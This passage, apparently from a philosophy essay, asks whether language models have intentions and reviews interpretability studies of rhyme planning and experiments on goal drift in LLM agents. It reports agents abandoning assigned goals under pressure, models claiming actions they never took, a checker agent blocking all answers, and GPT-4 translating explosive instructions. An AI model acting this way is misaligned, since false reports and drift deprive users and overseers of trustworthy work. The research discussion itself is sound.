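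Williams treats function vectors as candidates for intentions because each one represents a task and makes the network perform it on whatever word it is given. A person playing a game of opposites presumably has some state that does the same. But a switch that puts a calculator into "square root" mode also determines what the calculator does with every number, and nobody would say that the calculator has decided anything. The experiments show that the vector controls which task the network performs, but not that the network chose this task over others it could have performed.

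### A rhyme chosen in advance

Williams's other candidate comes from a 2025 experiment by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". This is the couplet that Beckmann and Butlin discuss. A model could improvise such a line, choosing one word after another and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

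To find out which, the researchers had to interpret the network's activations. This is hard because a single number usually helps to represent many different things. They therefore trained an auxiliary network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to re-express the activations as *features*. Most features are inactive at any given moment, and ideally each one responds to a single concept, such as rabbits. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down and let the network carry on from there. The Anthropic researchers call a feature an *output feature* if it pushes the network towards producing something. The experiment then went as follows:

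1. They looked at the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. A feature for "rabbit" was already active, along with features for other possible endings, such as "habit".
2. They suppressed the "rabbit" feature. The model now ended on other rhymes much more often, and it changed the words leading up to them, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".
3. They turned on a feature for an unrelated word, "green". The model could then end the line with "green", although it doesn't rhyme.

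The suppression and the insertion show that the model's state at the line break influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that the inserted word appeared in 70% of 25 poems, and that the same change at other positions had no effect. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) adds that the evidence comes from a few persuasive examples in one model, which outsiders can't inspect.

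### Planning in other models

Several groups have since looked for the same thing in models whose weights are public. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two requirements for planning. An internal state must cause the model to produce a particular later word (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to choose earlier words that lead up to that word (backward planning). They show why both matter with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A network may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and this may be why it later writes "Austin". But it would have written "is" anyway, so the representation of Austin did not affect the choice of that earlier word.

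Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". If the answer is "accountant", the model should write "an" first. The largest model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the smallest two always wrote "a". Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. When they switched such features off, the largest model became less likely to write "an". When they turned them up to five times their usual strength in cases where a model had failed, its probability of writing "an" rose sharply.

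The "accountant" feature pushes the network towards "an" mostly through other features, such as one that promotes saying "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the "accountant" feature while holding all the others fixed, and its effect became much weaker. Most of the effect is therefore not a direct association like the one between "salt" and "pepper". A later word does affect an earlier one here, but only the word immediately before it.

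Couplets require looking further ahead. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. For example, they averaged the activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "wing", did the same for lines that rhyme with "light", and took the difference. They then added a multiple of this difference to the activations of a single token at the end of a new first line. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", one model would normally write "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed successfully without the change.

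Maar and colleagues also checked whether the words before the rhyme prepared for it. They deleted the first line and the final rhyming word, then had the model complete what was left of the second line. Without the first line, there was nothing to rhyme with, yet every model produced a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. Subject matter could explain part of this, since a poem about stars is likely to end in "night" or "light" anyway. But when the researchers had steered the second line towards a new rhyme, the models completed it with that rhyme at a similar rate, even though the first lines were the same as before.

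Hanna and Ameisen found much less backward planning in couplets. Their largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, and when they steered it towards a different rhyme, it produced that rhyme about 40% of the time. They then removed the last word from the second lines written with and without steering, and had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. Steering had changed the earlier words in the line, but the model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after the changed words than after the original ones.

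These results may be compatible. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a slight tendency in the remaining words would show up. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering, and the line and the steering each affect the rhyme strongly enough to hide a slight tendency. If so, the early words in these models lean towards the planned rhyme without depending on it. Hanna and Ameisen did find some features in the larger models that prepare for a short phrase, such as one for "night" that becomes active before the model writes "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

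### Encoded at the line break, but mostly unused

The "rabbit" feature was active at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether other models also store a plan there and whether they use it. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. In the larger models, probes predicted the coming rhyme much better from activations at the line break than from those at later positions. Earlier work with probes had often treated this kind of success as enough to show planning.

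Ma and Rui then swapped activations between prompts, which is called *activation patching*. Arghal and colleagues did the same with their grids. For example, Ma and Rui ran a model on a line ending in "a sudden sense of fright" and on the same line ending in "fear". They copied the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the model's next line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the percentage of lines that took the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in every layer, over five pairs of prompts with 20 attempts per pair.

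| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word ("fright") | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion weights | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion weights | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion weights | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the information it had encoded at the line break. About halfway through its layers, a few *attention heads*, the parts of a network that copy information from one position in the text to another, moved the rhyme from the word "fright" to the line break. Ma and Rui traced nearly all of this effect to five heads. In the other models, the information at the line break seems to be a by-product of reading the first line.

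These models do use the rhyme, but they get it from the word "fright" itself. According to Hanna and Ameisen, when Qwen-3 nears the end of the second line, features for being near the end of a line become active and cause the model to retrieve the sound from the end of the first line. Maar and colleagues also found that their change worked in every model when made at the last word of the first line. When made at the line break, it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2 with 9 billion weights and Gemma-3 with 27 billion. The studies therefore agree fairly well about where the information is.

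They agree less about whether this is planning. A poet might write most of a line, look back at "fright", and only then look for a rhyme. If someone had changed "fright" to "fear", her line would end differently, but that wouldn't show that she had planned the ending. Changing a network's activations at the rhyme word may likewise just change its record of the first line. Stronger evidence of a plan comes from changing activations at the line break, or from showing that the words before the rhyme set it up.

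Jacopin found even less planning in two small models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. He gave Gemma a four-line poem missing only its final word, suppressed the features for the natural rhyme, and inserted a feature for "around" at each of 31 positions in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 5 in 100 million at 30 of them, but rose to 46% at the last, just before the missing word. Jacopin at first presented this as a replication of Anthropic's finding. In a revised version, he points out that the effective position is different and that changes at the line break have no effect in these models. The models seem to select the rhyming word only when they are about to produce it.

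All the models in these studies are small or old by current standards, so a failure to plan ahead doesn't show that newer models would fail too. Size doesn't fully explain the results, because the Gemma model with 27 billion weights used the line break, while the larger Llama model, with 70 billion, did not.

### How well the candidates fit

Williams calls the overall result "a mixed bag". His verdicts on the two candidates are roughly these:

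| Mark | Function vectors | Output features such as "rabbit" |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Some evidence, with complications | Some evidence, with complications |
| Range of distances in time | Fairly strong case | Fairly strong case |
| Range of abstraction | Fairly strong case | Fairly strong case |
| Commitment | Weak | Weak |
| Planning | Little evidence, as the research didn't look for it | Fairly strong case |

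In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have intentions of the right kinds. This argument doesn't settle whether language models are agents. An intention to end a line with "rabbit" isn't an intention to communicate anything, so a model could have it and still produce text that is meaningless by their standard. Similarly, a cat may intend to catch a bird even if it means nothing by its miaow.

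**Directive function.** Both candidates cause the model to produce something, so they meet this mark if causing the right output is enough. But many philosophers think a state's function also depends on why evolution or training favoured it, as with the toad's perceptual state. A language model doesn't write anything while it is learning to predict existing text, so a feature that now makes it write "rabbit" may have developed because it helped predict "rabbit" in other people's poems. Some later training, however, rewards models for text they generate themselves. Williams thinks output features may therefore have the function of directing output in some models but only happen to direct it in others.

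A related problem is that a vector can become active before the model starts writing. A chatbot processes the user's whole message before it writes anything, so if the vector for opposites becomes active halfway through the message, it isn't directing any output at that moment and may only represent what the user is doing. This objection applies less to the "rabbit" feature, which was active at the end of the prompt, where writing begins.

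The "rabbit" feature could still be a forecast, something like a belief that the line will end in "rabbit". For most systems, one could tell a forecast from an intention by seeing what happens when the facts don't match it. A weather forecaster who predicts rain and sees sunshine changes the forecast, whereas someone who intends to water the garden and sees dry soil fetches the hose. This test works badly on a system that uses its own predictions to write, because a forecast of "rabbit" helps to make itself true. When "green" was inserted, the model wrote it where a rhyme belonged, which could have resulted from either an intention to write "green" or a badly mistaken forecast. Evidence that the feature also shapes the words before the rhyme slightly favours an intention, because intentions more typically involve preparation. But a forecast about the end of a line could also affect forecasts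 about its middle.

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came on average about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary prose, their probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequency alone. So the distances are real but tiny compared with how far ahead a person can intend to retire, and on current evidence they depend on the task. The range of abstraction is more impressive. A function vector can represent finding an opposite without specifying a word, and a couplet can involve a feature for a sound as well as one for a particular word.

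Features at different levels of abstraction also interact. Williams describes a circuit in which a feature for rhyming with "it" activates the feature for "rabbit", somewhat as an intention to travel leads to an intention to buy a ticket. The "rabbit" feature then influences the words the model writes before "rabbit". This matches the part of Bratman's account in which people fill in the means to an end. But an intention should also rule out competing options, and the feature for rhyming with "it" activates "habit" as well.

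### Why commitment is the weakest mark

At the end of the carrot line, the features for several end words are active together, and all of them seem to influence what the model writes next. The program then picks the last word at random, weighted by the network's probabilities. Williams imagines that the model might end the poem with "rabbit" seven times out of ten. Intentions, unlike desires, are supposed to rule out the alternatives, and he concludes that the features bias the outcome without committing the model to it.

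This argument combines two claims, one about the random pick and one about the rival features, and the first is weaker. Developers can adjust how random the pick is with a setting called temperature. If the probabilities at the normal temperature are 70% for "rabbit", 20% for "habit" and 10% for "grab it", then at half that temperature the program squares them and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives "rabbit" about 91%. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most probable word. Hanna and Ameisen generated their second lines this way, so their models produced the same line every time. But the network computes the same thing from the same text at any temperature. If randomness were what ruled out commitment, developers could give a model commitment by changing a setting outside the network.

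An agent can also choose at random and then commit to its choice. Bratman's driver, who finds two highways equally good, might toss a coin on each of ten trips and take each highway five times. That wouldn't show a lack of commitment on any one trip, provided she stuck to the highway she had picked. Likewise, running a model ten times from the start and counting the endings measures how much its choices vary between runs. To test for commitment, an investigator should restart a single run many times from a point partway through and see whether the ending still varies.

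The rival features are a better reason for doubt, but not a conclusive one. Someone who has decided on chocolate cake may still want the fruit salad, so competing desires can survive a decision. The model could likewise have an intention despite its rival features, if it also has a state that settles the competition between them. Williams allows that researchers may find such a state, but he suspects they won't, because these networks always have many features active at once, and biasing the output is good enough for the tasks the networks learn.

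Some of Jacopin's results support him. If a choice is settled, small pushes should have little effect on it. Jacopin tested this by gradually increasing the strength of his interventions. When he pushed a network's internal state from one fact towards another, such as from France towards Germany in a question about capitals, the effect of small pushes mostly disappeared within a layer or two. For rhymes, he found no threshold below which pushes faded. Attention shifted roughly in proportion to the push until it levelled off, as it should if the plan to rhyme is a bias. This evidence is suggestive at best, because he measured shifts in attention rather than changes of word and used only a few prompts in two small models.

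Jacopin uses "irrevocable commitment" to mean only that once the middle layers of Gemma 2 have favoured a word, the later layers don't reverse the choice, even if he inserts a contrary feature at up to twice the strength. This happens while the network computes a single token, so it doesn't show that the choice would survive to the next token, which is what resisting reconsideration requires. Jacopin also concedes that networks of this design may rarely reverse a strong signal, whatever it represents.

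Williams may also be looking for commitment at the wrong level. Only one of "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" can end the line, but all three rhyme, so the model could be committed to rhyming while leaving the word open. In Bratman's linked video games, the player intentionally hits a target without having intended to hit that one. Similarly, a model could write "rabbit" intentionally without having intended that particular word. It would still need a stable intention to rhyme, and the evidence for one is uneven. The largest model that Hanna and Ameisen steered failed to rhyme in about 40% of its couplets, though this could be due to a lack of skill.

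### Whether written reasoning can supply commitment

Developers now train many models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model first writes, "I'll end on 'rabbit', so the line should be about an animal." Random sampling may have helped produce this sentence, and on another run the model might have written "habit" instead. But once written, the sentence names a single end word, and the network can use it in choosing every later word. If the model then reliably ends on the word it named, the choice is settled within each run, even though it varies between runs.

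But the sentence has to control what the model writes next. A model could write "I'll end on 'rabbit'" and then end on "habit" because features favoring other words were still influencing its output. Investigators can test for control by changing the word named in the sentence and leaving everything else the same. If the ending changes to match, the written plan helps determine it. They should also check whether the model drops its plan for no reason, since being committed to a plan includes sticking with it.

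The model may also have settled on an answer before it starts writing. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who nudged models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify them. Maar and colleagues treat this as a case of planning, because the model seems to start with the answer and choose its reasoning to fit. If so, the commitment didn't come from the written reasoning, but something else may have kept the answer fixed through a long stretch of text. A less interesting explanation is that the nudge stayed in the prompt and kept biasing every word. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could remove the nudge from both the prompt and the cached activations after the first sentence of reasoning, then see whether the model still reaches the same answer.

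When the commitment does come from writing, the decision, like the travel assistant's plan, belongs to the chatbot or the whole language-model agent and not to the network alone.

### Whether a model can recall what it intended

People can usually tell whether they meant to say something. If a woman's phone changes "see you at two" to "see you at ten", she knows she didn't mean "ten" because she remembers intending to write "two". A model that could do this would have access to a state that existed before its words and lasted after them. This would be relevant to whether its intentions persist, which is one part of commitment.

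A model's answer to a question about its intentions isn't enough evidence of them, because the model has learned from a great deal of text in which people talk about their intentions and could make up a plausible answer. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activations, so they could check the model's report against what they had inserted. In some situations, models detected the concept and identified it correctly. They also had some ability to recall earlier internal representations and distinguish them from text they had been given.

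The study also found that some models can tell their own outputs from words that someone else has inserted into their responses. A program can add these words to the text as if the model had written them. The network then processes them like any others, so it can't identify them by their labels alone.

A model might disown a word in its reply without recalling any intention. If it is discussing a crooked picture frame and the word "bread" appears in its reply, it could disown the word simply because it doesn't fit, which a stranger reading the conversation could also notice. To rule this out, researchers need to keep the text the same and change only the model's earlier internal state. If inserting the concept of bread before the word appears makes the model accept "bread" as its own, its answer depends on that internal state and not just on how well the word fits.

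Even then, the model might be recalling a forecast rather than an intention, because someone who expects to hear "bread" is also less surprised when it comes. A model could also remember that it had been about to say "rabbit" even if it could still have said "habit" until the last word. So recall would show that the model can later use information about its earlier states, but researchers would still have to check separately whether those states had settled what it would say.

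## Look for intentions in what the system does

Investigators often can't look inside a system because many developers keep their models' weights private, but they can still change the system's situation and watch what it does. They can use one method to work out which outcomes the system chose its action to bring about, and another to see whether it sticks to a goal over time.

### Guaranteeing an outcome

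Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were sure to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of intention on this observation. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if a different action would be at least as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

They make this precise with structural causal influence models, which are diagrams of decisions, chance events and utilities (numbers for how good things are for the agent), with arrows from causes to effects. Everything except the decisions has a rule that sets its value from its causes and some random input. Guaranteeing an outcome means replacing its rule with a fixed value and leaving the other rules unchanged.

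In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurer pays $10,000, the garage is worth $4,000 to Bob, and he would pay $500 to spare the car. Starting the fire leaves him $10,000 − $4,000 − $500 = $5,500 better off. The table shows what *not* starting it would be worth to him if each outcome were going to happen anyway.

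| Guaranteed outcome | Value to Bob of not starting the fire | Did he intend the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays | $10,000 | Yes, because this is at least $5,500 |
| The garage is destroyed, so the insurer pays | 10,000 − 4,000 = $6,000 | Yes, as a means to the payment |
| Alice's car is destroyed | −$500 | No, because this is less than $5,500 |

Bob foresaw losing the car as clearly as he foresaw the payment. But he would still have had his reason for starting the fire if the car had already been a wreck. The definition therefore fits Bratman's view of the marathon runner, who knows he is wearing down his sneakers but doesn't intend to.

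Cases involving side effects remain controversial. *Contrastive Intentions* opens with a billionaire who pays Ben to pump poisonous gas into a house. The payment depends only on the pumping, so on Ward and colleagues' definition Ben doesn't intend any deaths that result, which many people will find too lenient. A broader notion, *indirect intent*, also covers near-certain side effects, such as the passengers' deaths when someone bombs a plane for the insurance money. This dispute matters for blame, but much less for agency, because the bomber at least intends to collect the money.

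The simple definition needs adjusting when someone acts for several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so donating is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she donated, keeping her money would be worth 4, so she would still donate. If two were guaranteed, keeping it would be worth 8, so she wouldn't. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee would be enough to change the decision. Any two of the three benefits form such a set, so Alice intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because no smallest set includes it.

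They also exclude lucky outcomes. A video app might recommend shows to keep people watching, and get credit for extra viewing when a user falls asleep with the app running. If the user would have fallen asleep whatever the app recommended, the app didn't intentionally cause the extra viewing.

### Inferring intentions from a change in behaviour

Bob's case is easy because the example specifies what he believes and how much he values each outcome. Nobody has this information about a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version of the definition. An investigator observes the system, guarantees an outcome and observes the system again. If the system changes its behaviour, it intended the outcome, subject to the same condition about smallest sets.

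They prove that the two versions agree if the system always behaves optimally, however its environment changes, and keeps its old behaviour only when that is strictly better than the alternative. The main step in the proof is that guaranteeing an outcome the old behaviour would have caused anyway doesn't change what the old behaviour earns. If an optimal system then switches, the new behaviour must earn at least as much, which is what the original definition requires.

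The behavioural test can mislead when a system makes mistakes. Arghal and colleagues' model sometimes fetched a key in their grid world even when there was no door to unlock. Someone applying the test to those runs might conclude that the model never fetched keys in order to open doors, when it may just have made an error.

The test can also be too easy to pass. In the formal definition, the system's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, has to change. But when Ward and colleagues test language models, they count any change in the meaning of a reply. By that standard, a thermostat intends to warm the room, since it switches the heating off when sunshine warms the room instead. They acknowledge that the behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate for systems that can be better modelled as rational. Passing the test is therefore good evidence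 of a goal-directing state, but weaker evidence of a decision, which requires the system to settle on something.

### A coin, an ambulance and a banana

Ward and colleagues apply the test to earlier experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Researchers had trained one system on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they guaranteed the coin by putting it directly in front of the system, the system ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't, by itself, its reason for going there. A system trained with coins in many different places stopped heading for the end when the coin was guaranteed, so it had intended to get the coin.

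They also tried the method on GPT-4, a 2023 model, by asking whether someone who might be having a heart attack should chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency number and not to self-treat. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended an aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It answered a question about breakfast by hinting at a long, yellow fruit. It agreed and dropped the hints when the user suggested a banana first, but kept hinting when the user suggested an apple. They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and it steered the user towards "monkey" first.

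The apple version makes the banana test more convincing because it shows that mentioning a fruit was not enough to stop the hints. The heart-attack test has no such control. A system that had only learned which advice goes with which emergency would give the same two answers. Both tests were also demonstrations, with no count of how often GPT-4 behaved this way.

In another example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied mechanically, the test implies, strangely, that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case it may originally have intended to teach the user. An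 investigator could mention C-4 in the original request without saying that the user already knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the name would explain the change, rather than the guarantee that the user already had the knowledge.

Ward and colleagues admit that their method assumes a system chooses near-optimally using a causal model of its environment, and that it is unclear how far language models do this. The investigator's causal model also has to match the system's. Otherwise, an intervention meant to guarantee one outcome may change something else that matters to the system.

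### Choice with commitment

The method of guaranteeing outcomes identifies the aim of an action, but an intention can also concern the future. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, analyse intention as a goal that an agent has chosen and is committed to. Their central notion is a *persistent goal*. According to *Cohen and Levesque*, a 1994 summary of their theory, an agent has a persistent goal if:

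1. it has the goal that something will eventually be true, and believes that it isn't true yet;
2. it won't drop the goal until it believes either that it has achieved the goal or that it never will.

An agent intends to do something, then, if it has a persistent goal of doing it immediately after believing that it is about to. The belief requirement excludes accidents. Someone who intends to ring a doorbell but falls against the button hasn't done what she intended.

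The second condition is too strict for most human intentions. A woman who intends to fly to a conference should give up the trip if the conference moves online, even though she could still fly. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) notes that Cohen and Levesque don't analyse these "other reasons" for dropping a goal. But investigators can still look for the pattern the condition describes. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) measures it with an "intention quotient". A system is committed to a goal if its quotient stays high from some point on, and falls significantly only when the system believes that it has achieved the goal or can't achieve it.

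Following Bratman, Cohen and Levesque also hold that intentions make agents look for means and filter out conflicting intentions. This suggests four checks:

- Does the system keep its goal when something distracts or tempts it?
- Does it drop the goal once it has achieved it or found it impossible?
- Does it supply missing means?
- Does it reject tasks that are incompatible with the goal?

A system with plan-states should pass all four, at least most of the time, but a system that fails them could still make decisions about what to do now.

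### Keeping a goal under pressure

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested how well language-model agents keep to a goal. They put each agent in charge of a simulated investment fund and told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock served both goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news stories, emails from unhappy stakeholders and distracting technical questions. The messages contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to adopt it.

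They measured *goal drift* by comparing the agent with a version of itself that faced no pressure. If the version without pressure put 80% of its available money into the right stocks and the agent under pressure put in 60%, the score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. They averaged the scores over 20 runs.

When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

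A high score doesn't always show a lack of commitment, because an intention should persist unless there is reason to reconsider, and some of the messages offered reasons. A fund manager who moves her money after reading about contaminated groundwater isn't fickle. Arike and colleagues also found that messages worked better when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train these models to value. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tests for the same effect in agents writing software under a constraint. It identifies three likely causes of drift: how well the constraint fits the model's values, how much pressure there is to violate it, and how much text has built up.

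Newer models do better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reran the profit task with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They scored a fully invested fund by the share of its money in the wrong stocks. Apart from minor fluctuations, all the newer models scored zero for all 30 quarters. Most of them also drifted little in a simulated emergency room where they were told to put insured patients first, even though critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step.

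But many of these models drifted from the goal when they took over from a weaker model. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 quarters and then had each newer model continue from its record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to making profits. Results varied a lot between runs, and most models recovered in the emergency room setting.

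### Dropping a goal

An agent can keep to a goal under pressure out of habit. If it bought profitable stocks in the first quarter, it can pass by doing the same thing 29 more times. Arike and colleagues therefore also tested whether agents could switch goals. They gave the agent a long-term goal of minimising emissions but told it to maximise profits first, until the fund reached a certain size. The agent had to check the fund's size, notice when it had reached the target, and start minimising emissions instead.

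Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens of pursuing profits. In 240 runs, it never put new money into the wrong stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Across the models, failing to sell old stocks was a bigger problem than buying the wrong new ones.

To find out why, Arike and colleagues first replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length. The agents drifted much less, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. The researchers then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of random replies, which suggests that the agents were copying patterns from their own record. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

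Menon and colleagues found a similar problem when newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini ten quarters after the first phase should have ended. Most recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks. They may have dropped the old goal without working out everything the new one required. Unclear instructions can have a similar effect. GPT-5-mini often failed to return fully to pursuing profits until the researchers stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

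A system can also hold on to a means for too long. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as a temporary subgoal taking over from the task it serves. For example, an agent whose role is to check answers may reject every answer open to the slightest doubt, so the group never finishes. Its subgoal is neither achieved nor impossible, so the strict definition of a persistent goal permits it to continue. It should drop the subgoal because rejecting answers no longer helps with the task. This is one of the "other reasons" that Cohen and Levesque left out.

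These experiments don't test whether an agent drops a goal that has become impossible. An investigator could test this by permanently closing the market for one kind of stock and checking whether the agent keeps trying to buy it after reading an announcement of the closure.

### Supplying means and refusing conflicts

If a woman promises to wake a friend at six but knows she will be asleep herself, she sets an alarm. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do the equivalent, using 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." In some setups, the model had a suitable tool, such as one for creating reminders. In others, it had no such tool and would not run again until the user sent another message.

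A response failed if the model promised something it couldn't do, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or made a feasible promise without using the tool needed to keep it. Given no tools and no information about when they would run, four models with 8 to 14 billion weights failed in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4%. It avoided failing mainly by declining or asking questions. The 4.4% figure is less certain because GPT-6.1 Sol also graded the responses, including its own.

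Every model sometimes promised a reminder without creating one, although it had a tool for doing so. There may have been no intention behind the promise, or the model may have had an intention and failed to find a way to carry it out. Either way, "I'll remind you tomorrow" is poor evidence of an intention. Some of the other failures were due to a lack of information. When Tang and colleagues told the smaller models that they ran only when the user wrote, failures fell by nearly half in setups where the request was impossible. Similar information made no difference where a scheduling tool existed.

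There is less evidence on whether models reject incompatible tasks. Menon and colleagues told agents to maximise profits, then added a user message telling them to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept maximising profits in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the user. This test mostly measures which instruction has more authority. An agent that switches to the user's goal hasn't failed to reject incompatible tasks, because it has dropped one plan for another instead of trying to follow both.

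A better test would use a conflict that nobody points out. Suppose the travel assistant has booked its user on a flight to Lisbon for the evening of 11 May, and she asks it to reserve a table near her home that evening. If its plan for the trip limits the options it considers, it should notice the clash and ask which she wants, so it fails the test if it books the table without comment.

### A held intention or a reread instruction

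In the drift experiments, the instructions stay in the text that the network processes at every step. An agent that decided afresh each time could keep to its goal perfectly by following them. Similarly, a shop that hired a new assistant every hour could keep to one goal if each assistant read the same notice on the wall.

Menon and colleagues had an agent maximise profits for 15 quarters. They then edited its original instructions to call for minimising emissions instead, without announcing the change, and ran the same model for another 10 quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, as one would expect if they were following the current instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently stuck to profits, while the version of Claude that reasons in writing first usually switched.

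The models that stuck to profits might have been keeping an intention, but they might also have been copying their earlier trades or have missed the edit. Switching doesn't rule out an intention, because someone who intends to do what her employer asks should change what she does when the request changes.

A choice that the instructions leave open would be a more informative test. Suppose an agent has to order chairs from one of two suppliers, both charging $100 per chair, and picks the first. Before it pays, the second supplier cuts its price to $99. If nothing else has changed, an agent that decides afresh at each step should switch, while one that treats the matter as settled should stay unless the saving is big enough to justify reopening it. The instructions don't name a supplier, so rereading them can't explain why the agent stays.

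The agent could still be copying its record, so the next step should require something new, such as directing the first supplier's driver to a loading bay. The investigator should also repeat the test with different suppliers and price cuts, in case the agent just favours the first name on a list or ignores small savings. If the agent stuck to its choices, this would show that the whole system had kept the decision in its text or files, but not that the network alone had kept it.

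### Whether training by reward rules out commitment

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, doubt that chatbots have the intentions that many philosophers think communication requires. One of their arguments is that forming an intention involves commitment, which limits what an agent goes on to consider, so the agent may miss the best course of action. Chatbots, they argue, learn from rewards to make approximately optimal choices, and it isn't clear that choosing this way involves any commitment. They think this is still true when a chatbot uses tools or reasons in writing, because the same reward model determines which output it prefers.

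Stone and Stojnić are right that training by reward doesn't guarantee commitment, but it doesn't rule commitment out either, because optimising a system can produce one that doesn't itself optimise at every step. The finished network normally generates text without using the reward model. Its computation for each token is limited, so it is rather like Bratman's planners, who can't work out the best action at every moment.

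Rewards can even favour commitment. Suppose a system has ten steps to finish a task and can use either of two methods, each of which takes eight steps. Changing methods means starting again, so a system that changes after three steps has only seven left, fails and earns nothing. Training would favour systems that stick with the method they chose. Some might do this because they compare the methods again at every step and always reach the same answer, but others might stop comparing them. The supplier test could help tell these two kinds of system apart.

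GPT-5.1's record in the drift experiments could reflect commitment, or it could reflect repeatedly making the best choice under clear instructions. Stone and Stojnić's argument is therefore a good reason not to infer commitment from skilful behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that a system trained by reward must lack commitment.

### Whether language models can have intentions about minds

A narrower denial comes from Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*. He takes no position on whether language models can form intentions in general. He argues only that they can't form intentions about mental states, such as an intention to make someone believe that it is raining. The argument runs roughly as follows:

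1. No system can learn what causes what from statistical patterns alone, unless it starts with some causal assumptions.
2. Standard language models start with no such assumptions and learn only from statistical patterns, so they don't understand causation.
3. Understanding beliefs, desires and intentions requires understanding what they cause and what causes them.
4. So language models don't understand mental states and can't form intentions about them.

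The first step comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia in Spain, where rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The researchers who studied the records think that droughts both led people to pray and tended to end in rain. But we can't tell from the correlation alone whether they are right or the prayers caused the rain.

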